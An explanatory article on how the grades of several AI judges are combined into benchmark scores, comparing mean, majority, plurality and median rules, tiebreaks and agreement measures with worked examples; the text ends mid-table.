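# Aggregation rules for panels of AI judges: mean, majority, median and tiebreak on ordinal labels

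## What a panel of AI judges is and how its verdicts become a score

A panel of AI judges is a group of language models that each grade the same outputs of AI systems. A rule then combines their grades into one verdict. Developers use panels in benchmarks, the standard tests that rank AI systems, and in routine checks of products built on language models. The usual rules take the mean, the label most judges gave, or the median, with some provision for ties. These rules do not always give the same verdict, and the benchmarks and software packages of 2026 have not settled on one.

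Language models are used as judges because older automatic methods grade free text poorly. A program can grade a multiple-choice answer by comparing letters, but matching text this way doesn't work for essays and makes mistakes even on short answers. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found that string matching unfairly marked down the Command models of their own company, Cohere, for writing in British or Canadian English, because the reference answers typically gave dates in the American order. Human graders would rarely make that mistake, but they are slow and expensive when a benchmark has thousands of answers.

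### From prompt to label

A judge is an ordinary language model with a grading prompt. According to *Model Grading*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect evaluation software, the default prompt contains the question, the answer to be graded, a criterion (for instance, that the answer should name Paris as the capital of France), and instructions to reason first and end with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. A program then searches the judge's text for the last grade in that form, because an earlier one may repeat the prompt or come from the graded answer. If the program finds no valid grade, that judge has no label for the item.

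Prompts for a graded scale are similar. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) gave 17 judges a news article, a summary of it and the rubric for one quality, such as coherence or fluency, and asked for a single integer from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The instruction labels only the two ends of the scale, so unless the rubric describes the levels between them, each judge sets its own boundary between a 2 and a 3. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026), which has judges rate 3,200 generated test items, describes all five levels for each quality.

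A label that can take only two values, such as correct and incorrect, is binary. Many benchmark designers prefer binary labels and break a big question into small ones to get them. Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, split each expert answer about a set of office documents into separate claims, about 45 per question in the harder part of the test, and asked the judges only whether the system's response contained each claim. An ordinal label comes from a longer ordered list, like the 1 to 5 above. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, uses scores from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. These scores are eleven ordered categories, and a step of 0.1 may not represent the same difference in quality everywhere on the scale. In a pairwise verdict, the judge sees two outputs and picks the better one, often with "about equal" as a further option. Evaluators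 commonly run each pair in both orders, since a judge may favour whichever output comes first.

### Two steps from labels to a leaderboard

Suppose three judges, A, B and C, grade three summaries by one candidate on the five-level scale.

| Item | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The running example uses three items, each labeled by three judges. The first item's labels are (2,2,5), so two judges agree and the third is three levels away. The second item's labels are (2,4,5), so no two judges agree, though two of them are in the upper part of the scale. The third item's labels are (1,3,5), which spread evenly from the bottom of the scale to the top.

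This table is turned into a leaderboard score in two steps. First, an aggregation rule combines the labels in each row into one verdict for that item. Then a second rule combines the verdicts into one score for the candidate. The leaderboard ranks all candidates by this score. If both rules are the mean, the verdicts are 3, 3.67 and 3, and the candidate scores 3.22. If the first rule is the median and the second is the mean, the verdicts are 2, 4 and 3, and the candidate scores 3.00.

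The second rule gets less attention than the first, probably because it is nearly always some kind of average. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* gives accuracy as the typical choice in Inspect, which for right-or-wrong labels is the share of correct items. The result can depend on whether claims or questions are weighted equally. Shaik and colleagues pool all claims, so a question with 60 claims counts more than one with 30. They also computed a version that weights every question equally. Their three systems ranked the same both ways, but in general the rankings can differ.

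Some benchmarks reverse the steps and average each judge's labels over all items before combining the judges. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* computes a mean over 200 items for each of two judges, averages the two means, and multiplies the result by 20 to fit a hundred-point scale, so the lowest possible score is 20, not 0. With means, the order makes no difference as long as no label is missing. In the table above, the judges' own means are 1.67, 3 and 5, and their average is again 3.22. With medians, the order can matter. If A and B exchange their labels on the second item, the median for that item is still 4, and the score from combining the judges on each item first is still 3.00. But the judges' means become 2.33, 2.33 and 5, and their median is 2.33. A description of a benchmark that uses the median is therefore incomplete unless it states whether this is the median of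 the labels on each item or of the judges' means.

### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers evaluate a panel by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which human raters gave to the same items. Exact agreement is the share of items on which the verdict and the reference label are identical. It is easy to interpret, but it can overstate how good a judge is. If the human raters labeled 90% of answers "correct", a judge that gives every answer that label has 90% exact agreement.

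Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed share of agreement and p_e for the share that would arise by chance, given how often each side uses each label,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The always-"correct" judge gets 0.

On an ordinal scale plain kappa has a defect, because it counts a 4 in place of a 5 as just as wrong as a 1 in place of a 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa makes the penalty grow with the square of the distance between the labels. Let D_o be the average squared distance between the panel's label and the human label for the same item, and D_e the average squared distance if one paired the panel's labels with the human labels at random. Then

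κ_w = 1 − D_o / D_e.

Suppose people label five items 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, one panel returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, and another returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 1. Both panels have exact agreement of 80% and a plain kappa of 0.75. For the first, D_o is 0.2 and D_e is 3.4, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.94. For the second, D_o is 3.2 and D_e is 4.0, which gives 0.20. However, squaring the difference between labels treats them as evenly spaced numbers, which is one of the things in dispute about the mean.

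Someone who only wants a ranking can compare rankings directly. Kendall's tau takes the number of candidate pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Four candidates form six pairs, so if two neighbours change places, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks instead of scores. Kendall's, Spearman's and Pearson's measures all stay the same if a judge grades everything exactly one level too low, whereas exact agreement would drop to zero. A panel can therefore be excellent for ranking candidates but poor for deciding whether any of them is good enough, so readers have to check whether a paper reports agreement on rankings or on exact grades.

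### Where panels came from

By 2023, a common way to grade free text was to ask GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Researchers soon tried using several judges together. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes ChatEval as giving each judge a persona, having the judges debate the text over several turns, and then taking a vote or an average. Verga and colleagues dropped the debate and had each judge grade alone. Their "Panel of LLM evaluators", or PoLL, consisted of three smaller models from different makers: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

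They had several complaints about the single large judge. It tended to favour its own outputs (see "When a judge has a stake in the result" below). It cost far more than the whole panel, with GPT-4 Turbo at $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, against $1.25 and $4.25 for the panel. Its grades also shifted with small changes to the prompt.

On three sets of factual questions, the panel's kappa with human graders was 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, while GPT-4's was 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830. On a harder set of open requests, the panel's ranking of models had a Kendall's tau of 0.778 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. GPT-4's ranking had a tau of 0.667.

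The result is real but narrower than its reputation. On the third question set, Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel (0.873). Much of GPT-4's deficit on the first set came from the prompt, since adding an instruction not to overthink raised its score from 0.627 to 0.725. The comparison also changed the number of judges, their makers and their size all at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from combining verdicts.

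Verga and colleagues used a vote for correct-or-incorrect labels, which always has a winner with three judges. They used the mean for 1–5 scores because three judges often produced no clear majority. They also tried voting on these scores and using the mean only when there was no clear majority, which gave the same overall ranking.

### The rules in use in 2026

Recent benchmarks combine judges' verdicts in different ways. Shaik and colleagues cite PoLL as their precedent and take the majority verdict of three judges on each claim. *GPBam* takes the median of three judges' scores because judges may differ in severity and the median limits the effect of one unusually high or low score. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* averages two judges' scores. Not every benchmark uses a panel. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of practical legal work, tried three judges on a sample that human experts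 had graded and kept only the one whose scores correlated best with the experts'.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence of a rule in *DLawBench*, a benchmark in which AI systems interview a simulated client and write a legal memo. Each of three judges makes yes-or-no decisions about a consultation, the share of yeses becomes that judge's score, and the panel's score is the median of the three. Zhang and colleagues regard the median as the counterpart of a majority vote for continuous scores, because when one judge is unusually strict or lenient, the other two determine the score. A judge does not score candidates from its own maker. In those cases the panel's score is the mean of the other two, since two judges have no majority position. They also found that using the mean throughout would have changed scores for how well the memo covers the legal issues by 0.066 on average,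 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 51.3% of those scores by more than 0.05. These are scores for single consultations, so some of the changes will cancel when a candidate's score is averaged over hundreds of them.

Many evaluators never choose an aggregation rule, because their software has a default. Inspect's default, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, is a strict majority, which means more than half of the panel must return the same grade. Its earlier default was the most common grade, with ties going to whichever model came first in the user's list. TruLens, another evaluation package, defaults to the mean, but its guide, *LLM Jury*, recommends starting with three judges and either the median or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores. With three judges these are the same rule, because both return the middle score. Microsoft's tool Vally also defaults to the mean,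 on a 1–5 scale, according to *Grader*, its manual page for panels. The code of MLflow, a widely used package for machine-learning projects, offers a majority vote, the mean, the minimum and the maximum, but no median.

The packages define "majority" differently. TruLens and Vally convert each score to a pass or a fail at a threshold, then count those. With the threshold at 3, the labels (2,4,5) become fail, pass, pass, and the item passes, though no two judges gave the same label. Inspect and MLflow count the labels without converting them. The packages also differ in what they do when the count has no winner or a judge returns nothing usable.

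| Software | No winner under the majority rule | A judge returns no usable label |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect (UK AISI) | The item has no score | The threshold stays at half the full panel |
| TruLens | Median of the scores | The other judges decide |
| Vally (Microsoft) | Mean of the scores | The other judges decide |
| MLflow | The tied label that comes first in text order | An error, and no verdict |

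The middle column never applies to binary labels with three working judges, but it often applies to ordinal labels. Given (1,3,5), Inspect's default leaves the item out of the candidate's average, while MLflow's majority vote returns 1 because "1" sorts before "3" and "5". A comment in MLflow's code warns against using the vote on continuous numbers for this kind of reason.

An evaluator can put off choosing an aggregation rule. CVS Health's *Panel of LLM Judges* describes a tool that reports the mean, median, minimum and maximum side by side, and UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* explains how to make Inspect store every judge's label instead of a single verdict. Keeping the separate labels lets the evaluator apply another rule later without paying for the grading again.

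## Mean, majority and median applied to the same labels

Suppose n judges label an item on a scale from 1 to k, where k is 5 in the running example. The mean is the sum of their labels divided by n. The majority label is the one that more than half of the judges gave, and it may not exist. The plurality label, or mode, is the one that the most judges gave, and several labels can tie for it. If n is odd, the median is the middle label when the labels are sorted from lowest to highest, in position (n + 1)/2. If n is even, there is a lower and an upper median, and the evaluator has to specify which one to use (see "Ties, three-way splits and the deciding judge" below).

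| Labels | Mean | Majority | Plurality | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2,5) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (2,4,5) | 3.67 | none | three-way tie | 4 |
| (1,3,5) | 3 | none | three-way tie | 3 |

For the labels (2,2,5), the majority and the median are both 2, but the mean is 3, a label that no judge gave. The mean of (1,3,5) is also 3, which one judge did give.

With three judges, a short formula gives the difference between the mean and the median. Call the sorted labels l, m and h. Then

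mean − median = (l + m + h)/3 − m = [(h − m) − (m − l)]/3.

The mean and median agree when the middle label lies halfway between the other two, as in (1,3,5). Otherwise the mean falls on the side of the label farther from the median. The mean of (2,2,5) is 3, one level above its median, and the mean of (2,4,5) is about 3.67, a third of a level below its median. The difference is at most a third of the scale's length, or 1.33 levels on a 1–5 scale, which happens with (1,1,5) and (1,5,5).

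### Where majority and median coincide

If a majority label exists, it is also the median. In an odd panel of n = 2q + 1 judges, the median is the label in position q + 1 of the sorted list. A majority label occurs at least q + 1 times, and sorting puts all its copies next to each other. There are only q places on each side of the middle, so the copies must include the middle position. In an even panel, the same reasoning shows that the majority label fills both middle positions.

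An odd panel always has a majority on binary labels, because the judges cannot split evenly, and the median is always the majority label. A test that mixes binary and ordinal grades can therefore use the median for both. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) scores its panel of three language models this way, taking the median level for every grade.

The proof also covers three judges on a longer scale. If two judges agree, majority, plurality and median all return their shared label, so the median and the plurality can differ only when all three labels differ. This may be rare on a short scale. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, studied how chatbots respond when users disclose personal matters. Three judges rated replies as low, medium or high on behaviours such as agreeing with the user too readily, and the most common label became the verdict. All three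 labels differed in only 1.57% of these judgments, so the median would have given the same verdict at least 98% of the time. Three-way splits can occur in more ways on a five-level scale. With five judges, the median and the plurality can differ even without a tie for the most common label. For example, the labels (1,1,3,4,5) have a median of 3 and a plurality of 1.

### An ordinal label as a set of yes-or-no answers

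The link between the median and majority voting also holds for scales with more than two labels. A judge who assigns a label on a five-level scale in effect answers four yes-or-no questions: whether the output deserves at least a 2, at least a 3, at least a 4, and a 5. A judge who gives a 4 answers yes, yes, yes and no. One can then take a majority vote on each question. For the labels (2,4,5), the votes are as follows.

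| Question | Yes votes | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2? | 3 of 3 | yes |
| At least 3? | 2 of 3 | yes |
| At least 4? | 2 of 3 | yes |
| A 5? | 1 of 3 | no |

The highest level that a majority of judges gave or exceeded is 4, which is also the median. The two are equal for every odd panel. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) uses this rule to define grades in Majority Judgment, a voting method in which voters grade every candidate and each candidate receives the highest grade that an absolute majority approves. *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (2023) explains that a majority would reject any grade better than the median, and at least half of the voters would object to any worse grade.

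The mean uses the same four counts. Each label equals 1 plus its number of yes answers, so the mean is 1 plus the sum of the four shares of yes votes, or 1 + 3/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3 = 3.67. The median is the same sum with each share rounded to 0 or 1, so a 2–1 vote counts as a full yes instead of two thirds.

Suppose an output needs at least a 3 to pass. The median of an odd panel is 3 or higher exactly when most of the judges gave at least a 3, so it gives the same result as the pass-or-fail vote in TruLens and Vally. The mean can give a different result. An output with the labels (2,2,5) has a mean of 3 and passes, although two of the three judges gave it less than a 3.

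### What each rule minimises

Another way to compare the rules is to ask in what sense each verdict is close to the judges' labels. Wilkin and Beliakov (2014), in *Weakly monotone averaging functions*, describe an average as the value that minimises a penalty, which is a measure of the total disagreement between a verdict and the labels. For (2,2,5), three natural penalties have these values:

| Verdict | Sum of squared distances | Sum of distances | Judges who disagree |
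|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 18 | 6 | 2 |

Squared distance is smallest at 3, the mean. The other two penalties are smallest at 2, the median and the plurality label. To see that this is no accident, write v for the verdict and x̄ for the mean of the labels x₁, …, xₙ. Then

Σ(xᵢ − v)² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − v)².

The cross term is zero because deviations from the mean add up to zero. The verdict v doesn't affect the first sum on the right, and the last term is zero only if v = x̄. So the mean minimises squared distance.

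The median minimizes the total absolute distance between the verdict and the judges' labels. Raising the verdict by one level adds 1 to the total for every judge whose label is at or below the current verdict and subtracts 1 for every judge whose label is above it. As the verdict rises from the bottom of the scale, the total falls as long as more than half of the labels are above the verdict, and it stops falling at the median. The plurality label minimizes the number of judges who disagree with the verdict, because that number is the size of the panel minus the number of judges who gave that label.

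The yes-or-no questions give a second proof that the median minimises the total distance to the judges' labels. Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort (2014), in *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods*, write the distance between two labels as the number of these questions on which they differ. A 2 and a 5, for example, differ on three. The majority answer to each question disagrees with the fewest judges, so together the majority answers minimise the total. This holds even if some boundaries between labels count for more than others, because the majority answer is still the best choice at each boundary. The mean does depend on the relative size of the steps (see "When averaging ordered categories is meaningful" below).

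Wilkin and Beliakov cite a theorem that every averaging function minimises some penalty, so minimising a penalty is not enough reason to recommend a rule. The choice should depend on whether the penalty resembles the actual harm done by a wrong verdict.

That penalty depends on the distance from the right label, and the judges' labels are only evidence of what that is. Take the labels (1,1,3,4,5), and suppose that the human reference label is equally likely to match each of the five judges. It then has a 40% chance of being 1, and a 20% chance each of being 3, 4 or 5. The verdict 1 is exactly right twice as often as the verdict 3, but it is off by 1.8 levels on average, compared with 1.4 for 3. The expected squared error is lowest at the mean, 2.8. If only exact matches count, the best guess is always the most probable label, a standard result that *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024)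 states for zero-one loss. Real judges' labels don't represent the possible reference labels this neatly, particularly if the judges share mistakes, but the example shows that the same evidence can support three different verdicts, depending on how errors are scored.

The choice of rule therefore depends on how much worse a large error is than a near miss. Pedregosa and colleagues give the example of disease symptoms, where predicting "mild" is better than predicting "absent" if the true label is "severe". Plurality minimises a penalty that treats both errors as equally bad, which makes sense only if a nearly right label is no more useful than a completely wrong one. That seems uncommon for ratings of quality. Choosing between the median and the mean is harder. Plain distance, which the median minimises, treats one error of three levels as equal to three errors of one level, while squared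 distance, which the mean minimises, treats it as equal to nine. Pedregosa and colleagues note that plain distance is so common in research on predicting ordinal labels that some authors simply call it the ordinal regression loss, but that convention doesn't show how bad a large error is for a particular user.

Anyone who picks a measure of agreement with people makes the same choice, often without saying so. A comparison that reports only exact agreement will tend to favour plurality, and one that reports only quadratic-weighted kappa will tend to favour the mean, because it uses squared distances.

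### Plurality and the order of the labels

Plurality ignores the order of the labels, so it would work equally well for unordered labels such as topics. On an ordered scale, this means that raising some labels can lower the verdict. The plurality of (1,1,3,3,3) is 3. If two of the judges who gave a 3 raise their labels to 4 and 5, the labels become (1,1,3,4,5) and the plurality falls to 1. The mean rises from 2.2 to 2.8, and the median stays at 3.

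A rule is monotonic if raising an input never lowers the result. Wilkin and Beliakov use the mode as their standard example of an average that is not monotonic. The mode of (1,1,2,2,3,3,3) is 3, but if both 1s rise to 2, the mode falls to 2. They note that monotonicity matters in decisions because a better score on one criterion should not make the overall score worse. The mean and the median are both monotonic. Raising a label never reduces the number of judges at or above any level, and both rules depend only on those numbers.

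The mode does satisfy a weaker condition, since raising all the labels by the same amount never lowers it. Wilkin and Beliakov defend averages of this kind for image processing, where a single pixel brighter than its neighbours may be noise and need not make the region brighter. A similar argument could apply to a judge whose label is far from the others. But in the example with five judges, three think the output deserves at least a 3, and they lose only because they disagree about how good it is.

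In a three-judge panel, raising one label can lower the majority verdict only by creating a tie. For example, MLflow's majority vote returns 3 for (1,3,3) but 1 for (1,3,4). *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* argues for the median over the mode for grades because grades have an order. That seems right for quality ratings too, and is a reason not to extend majority voting from binary to ordinal labels just because the software allows it.

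### What the mean keeps

The mean depends on every label. For (2,2,3) and (2,2,5), the majority and the median are both 2, but the means are 2.33 and 3. The higher mean may reflect much more merit that one judge saw in the second output, or only that judge's leniency or a misreading, and the evaluator can't tell which from the mean alone.

Such differences can add up over many items. Suppose one candidate receives (4,4,5) on every item and another receives (4,4,4). They tie at 4 under the median, but the mean separates them, 4.33 to 4, because of the third judge's consistent preference. This separation is useful if the preference tracks quality, but misleading if the judge simply likes the first candidate's style.

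The usual argument for the median is that it limits the influence of one extreme label. With three judges, this is true when the other two agree. If they both give a 2, the median is 2 whatever the third judge gives. But the third judge has more influence when the other two are further apart. If they give 1 and 5, the median is always the third judge's label, so when that judge moves from 3 to 4, the median rises by a full level. The mean would rise by a third of a level whether or not the other two agreed.

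Wilkin and Beliakov call a rule "internal" if its result is always one of its inputs. Plurality and the median of an odd panel are internal, but the mean is not, and it can give a value such as 3.67 that isn't a level on the scale. If the verdict has to be a label with a written description, someone must round the mean, and rounding can select a description that no judge chose. If the verdict is one of several hundred numbers in an average, a fraction does no harm. For binary labels, the mean is the share of judges who said yes, which is 2/3 for (1,1,0).

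### Mean and median in DLawBench

The changes to *DLawBench* scores mentioned earlier come from a larger comparison by Zhang and colleagues. The benchmark has 461 cases, and each candidate interviews the client in every case four times, with the client cooperative, dependent, withdrawn or adversarial, for a total of 1,844 consultations per candidate. The judges were GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhang and colleagues recomputed 168,383 scores for which all three judges had graded the candidate, using the mean instead of the median. Judges do not grade candidates from their own maker, so the comparison leaves out the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which hold the top five places on the leaderboard.

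The table gives the absolute change in a consultation's score, on the scale from 0 to 1, when the mean replaces the median.

| What the score measures | Average change | 95th percentile | Share that changed by more than 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal issues addressed in the memo | 0.066 | 0.222 | 51.3% |
| Expected questions asked | 0.061 | 0.167 | 50.3% |
| Facts covered | 0.037 | 0.111 | 27.3% |
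| Facts treated correctly | 0.035 | 0.100 | 25.9% |
| Claims with support | 0.037 | 0.091 | 28.7% |

The number of scores is somewhat uncertain. The counts for these five measures add up to 142,413, or 195,451 with the two averages derived from them, and neither sum matches the stated total.

For four of the five measures, the largest change was 0.333, the maximum possible with three judges, which requires two judges at one end of the scale and one at the other. Zhang and colleagues observe that the two measures with the largest average changes call for the most professional judgment about the individual case. The length of the lists probably contributes too, and may explain some of the contrast between 51% and 26%. A case averages about seven expected questions and seven legal issues, but twelve facts. If two judges have the same score and the third differs on one criterion out of six, the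 mean differs from the median by 1/18, or 0.056, which is above the 0.05 threshold. With one fact out of twelve, the difference is only 0.028.

The comparison shows that the choice of rule affects the scores, but not which rule is more accurate, because it doesn't compare either rule's scores with the experts' labels. Zhang and colleagues favor the median because it protects against an unusually strict or lenient judge. They also point to the pattern (1,1,0), where the median is 1, the verdict of the two judges who agree, while the mean is 0.67, which matches no judge's decision.

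This is a good argument when there is a single yes-or-no criterion, since 0.67 is not a possible answer. But *DLawBench* takes the median of each judge's share of yeses, which can differ from the result of voting on each criterion. Suppose three judges each accept two of three criteria, and each rejects a different one. Every criterion then has two yes votes, so voting on each criterion would give the candidate a full score of 1. Each judge's share is 0.67, so the median and mean of the shares are also 0.67. The legal experts who checked the panel compared its verdicts on individual criteria with their own, so their high agreement supports voting on each criterion more directly than taking the median of the shares.

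Only part of the reasoning carries over to a 1–5 scale. The median still limits the effect of one extreme judge in (2,2,5). But a value between the judges' labels can now be meaningful. The mean here is 3, which is a level of the scale and may be the most sensible verdict if large errors are especially serious. In (2,4,5), no two judges agree, so no label has a majority. The median is 4 because two judges gave at least a 4 and two gave at most a 4.

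## Ties, three-way splits and the deciding judge

A rule that returns one label on most items can still fail on some of them. Each rule fails under different conditions.

| Rule | When it gives no single label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | No label has more than half the votes | (2,2,3,4,5) |
| Plurality | Two or more labels share the highest count | (2,2,4,4,5) |
| Median | The panel is even and the two middle labels differ | (2,2,4,5) |
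| Mean | Never, but the result may fall between two levels | (2,4,5) |

An odd number of judges rules out ties only when the labels are binary. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models chose among three labels, and their votes tied 4–4–1 or 3–3–3 on 11 of 1,000 items in one dataset and 4 of 1,000 in another. Three judges tie only when each chooses a different label, as in (2,4,5) or (1,3,5) in the running example. Ties between whole candidates are a separate problem (see "How aggregation changes the order of a leaderboard" below).

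### Even panels have two medians

When n is even, the lower median is the label in position n/2 of the sorted list, and the upper median is the next one. For (2,2,4,5) they are 2 and 4. In the yes-or-no questions used earlier, the judges split 2–2 on whether this output deserves at least a 3, and again on whether it deserves at least a 4. The lower median counts a 2–2 split as a no, and the upper median counts it as a yes. A common third option is the midpoint, here 3.

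All three values have a total distance of 5 from the judges' labels, so the penalty that justifies the median doesn't distinguish between them. The evaluator has to decide whether rating an output too high is worse than rating it too low. If the benchmark is meant to certify that outputs are good enough, the lower median is safer, because an output then reaches a level only if more than half the judges rate it at that level or higher. How often four judges leave this choice open is an empirical question (see "Which rule agrees best with human labels" below).

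With two judges, the lower median is the lower label, the upper median is the higher one, and the midpoint is the mean. So when Zhang and colleagues leave out one of their judges and take the mean of the other two, they are also taking the midpoint median. With only two judges, this median no longer protects against an extreme judge, because half of any change in one judge's score passes into the result.

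### Remedies for a three-way split

Suppose judges A, B and C give the labels 2, 4 and 5, and the evaluator wants the most common label. All three labels tie, so the verdict depends entirely on the tiebreak rule.

| Remedy | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 2, 4 or 5, each with probability 1/3 |
| Lowest tied label | 2 |
| Highest tied label | 5 |
| Average of the tied labels | 3.67 |
| Median of the tied labels | 4 |
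| A panel member named in advance | 2, 4 or 5, depending on who it is |
| A separate senior judge | Possibly any level from 1 to 5 |
| A and B first, C only if they differ | Still no majority, since C gives a 5 |

*Diverse by Reasoning* (2026), which combines language models' forecasts, uses random choice as the neutral reference for other tiebreaks. The expected score of random choice is the average score of the tied answers, so a fixed rule can beat it only by picking better-than-average answers. Random choice adds noise, but the noise shrinks over many items. If 100 of a candidate's 1,000 items split like this one, the random draws give its average score a standard deviation of about 0.012. Always taking the lowest label would put the average 0.167 below the expected result of random choice, and more items would not shrink that difference. That rule would also lower a candidate's score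 more the more often its outputs divide the judges.

Some tiebreaks are software defaults rather than deliberate choices. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) combined eleven models with a library that, like MLflow, gives ties to the label that comes first alphabetically. This had little effect there, since at most 1.44% of items tied in any of its five tests. But alphabetical order suits ordinal labels poorly. Among "low", "medium" and "high" it picks "high", and on a ten-point scale stored as text, "10" comes before "2". Software defaults can also break ties in human reference labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* traces 28 of its 3,000 reference labels to exact ties among 100 human annotators, which a Python default had broken based on the order in which the labels appeared. Reversing all 28 changed the panel's accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage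 points.

An evaluator can also leave the tie unsettled or ask more judges. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) describes both options and notes that asking until the tie breaks may take an impractical number of calls. Leaving tied items out, as Inspect does by default, makes the candidate's score depend only on the items that the judges found easy to agree on.

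### What JudgeBlender found

*JudgeBlender* (Rahmani, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2024) compared four tiebreaks. Its judges rated how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), and the study compared the panels' verdicts with human labels for 4,423 query–passage pairs. One panel consisted of three small models, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama-3-8B, each with its own prompt. The other used Llama-3-8B with three different prompts. If at least two of the three labels agreed, that label was the verdict, and the tiebreak applied only when all three differed.

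The table shows Cohen's kappa between the panel's labels and the human labels, and Kendall's tau between the rankings of search systems that the two sets of labels produce. The rankings use NDCG@10, which scores a system higher for putting relevant passages near the top of its first ten results.

| Tiebreak | Three models: κ | Three models: τ | Three prompts: κ | Three prompts: τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
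| Random | 0.262 | 0.957 | 0.244 | 0.931 |
| Lowest | 0.260 | 0.948 | 0.202 | 0.909 |
| Highest | 0.254 | 0.940 | 0.222 | 0.909 |
| Average | 0.255 | 0.961 | 0.240 | 0.953 |

The tiebreak hardly affected kappa with three models but mattered more with three prompts, where taking the lowest or the highest label gave a lower kappa than the best single prompt (0.237). Averaging gave the best ranking in both panels. Random choice had the highest kappa in both, which is probably luck, since a random draw uses no information about the passage. The evidence is limited to one dataset with 25 test queries and to models that were small even in 2024.

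On a scale from 0 to 3, a three-judge majority vote with an averaging tiebreak always gives the median, provided the average is rounded to the nearest level. When two judges agree, their shared label is the median. Three different labels can only be (0,1,2), (0,1,3), (0,2,3) or (1,2,3), and their rounded averages are 1, 1, 2 and 2, which are also their medians. On a scale from 1 to 5, the two rules differ only for (1,2,5) and (1,4,5).

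### Two judges, and a third if they differ

Rahmani and colleagues suggested that future work use another language model to break ties. Badshah and Sajjad (2025) did this for binary labels in *DAFE*. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B first decided whether an answer was correct, and GPT-3.5 Turbo graded it only if they disagreed.

On binary labels, this always gives the majority verdict of all three. If the first two judges agree, they already have two of the three votes, and the third can't change the result. If they disagree, the vote is 1–1 and the third judge's label decides, just as it would in a full panel. The argument assumes that the third judge would give the same label whether or not the others disagreed, so it must not see their verdicts. With P for the probability that the first two disagree, the expected number of calls per item is

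2(1 − P) + 3P = 2 + P.

Badshah and Sajjad report large gains in accuracy. On answers by the model Mixtral to one set of factual questions, the panel's kappa with the human majority was 0.913, compared with 0.815, 0.879 and 0.728 for the individual judges. These gains come from the majority vote, and using the third judge only when the first two disagree just reduces the number of judge calls.

The Office Comprehension Benchmark gives realistic values of P. For each of their three judges, Shaik and colleagues counted how often the other two disagreed about a claim.

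| Judge left out | The other two disagree | Calls per claim if this judge is held back | This judge's own pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.0% | 2.14 | 63.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 2.11 | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 22.0% | 2.22 | 53.6% |

This saves 26% to 30% of the calls needed to have all three judges label every claim. If the judges' prices differ, holding back a judge that costs c per call saves (1 − P)c per claim, so an expensive judge may be worth holding back even if the other two disagree more often. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, extend this idea to larger panels, using a small set of labeled items and the judges' costs to plan which judges to call on which items and when to stop. Holding back the third judge leaves no third label on items where the first two agreed, so the evaluator can't later recompute the scores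 with the mean.

Shaik and colleagues conclude from the ties that all three judges contribute, because no pair reproduces the panel's verdicts on its own. Their figures also show who decides. When three binary labels are not unanimous, exactly one judge is alone against the other two, and two judges disagree only if one of them is that judge. Write a, g and t for the shares of claims on which Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4, respectively, is alone. Then

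g + t = 14.0%, a + t = 11.1%, a + g = 22.0%.

The solution is a = 9.55%, g = 12.45% and t = 1.55%. GPT-5.4 alone would have given the panel's verdict on about 98% of the claims. Claude is the most lenient of the three judges and Gemini the strictest, and when those two disagree, GPT-5.4 casts the deciding vote. If judges differ mainly in severity, a panel of three can give nearly the same verdicts as one of its members, but this doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is right.

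### When the third judge gives a third label

With ordinal labels, the third judge may agree with neither of the first two. If A gives a 2, B gives a 4 and C gives a 5, no label has a majority, even though the evaluator has paid for all three calls. The evaluator can make the third judge an adjudicator, whose decision is final. The adjudicator may have to pick one of the first two labels or may be allowed to give any label. Alternatively, the evaluator can count the third label as an ordinary vote and take the median of the three. The table compares these options for first labels of 2 and 4, assuming that an adjudicator who must pick chooses the label nearer to its own.

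| Third judge's own label | Must pick 2 or 4 | Free choice | Median of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
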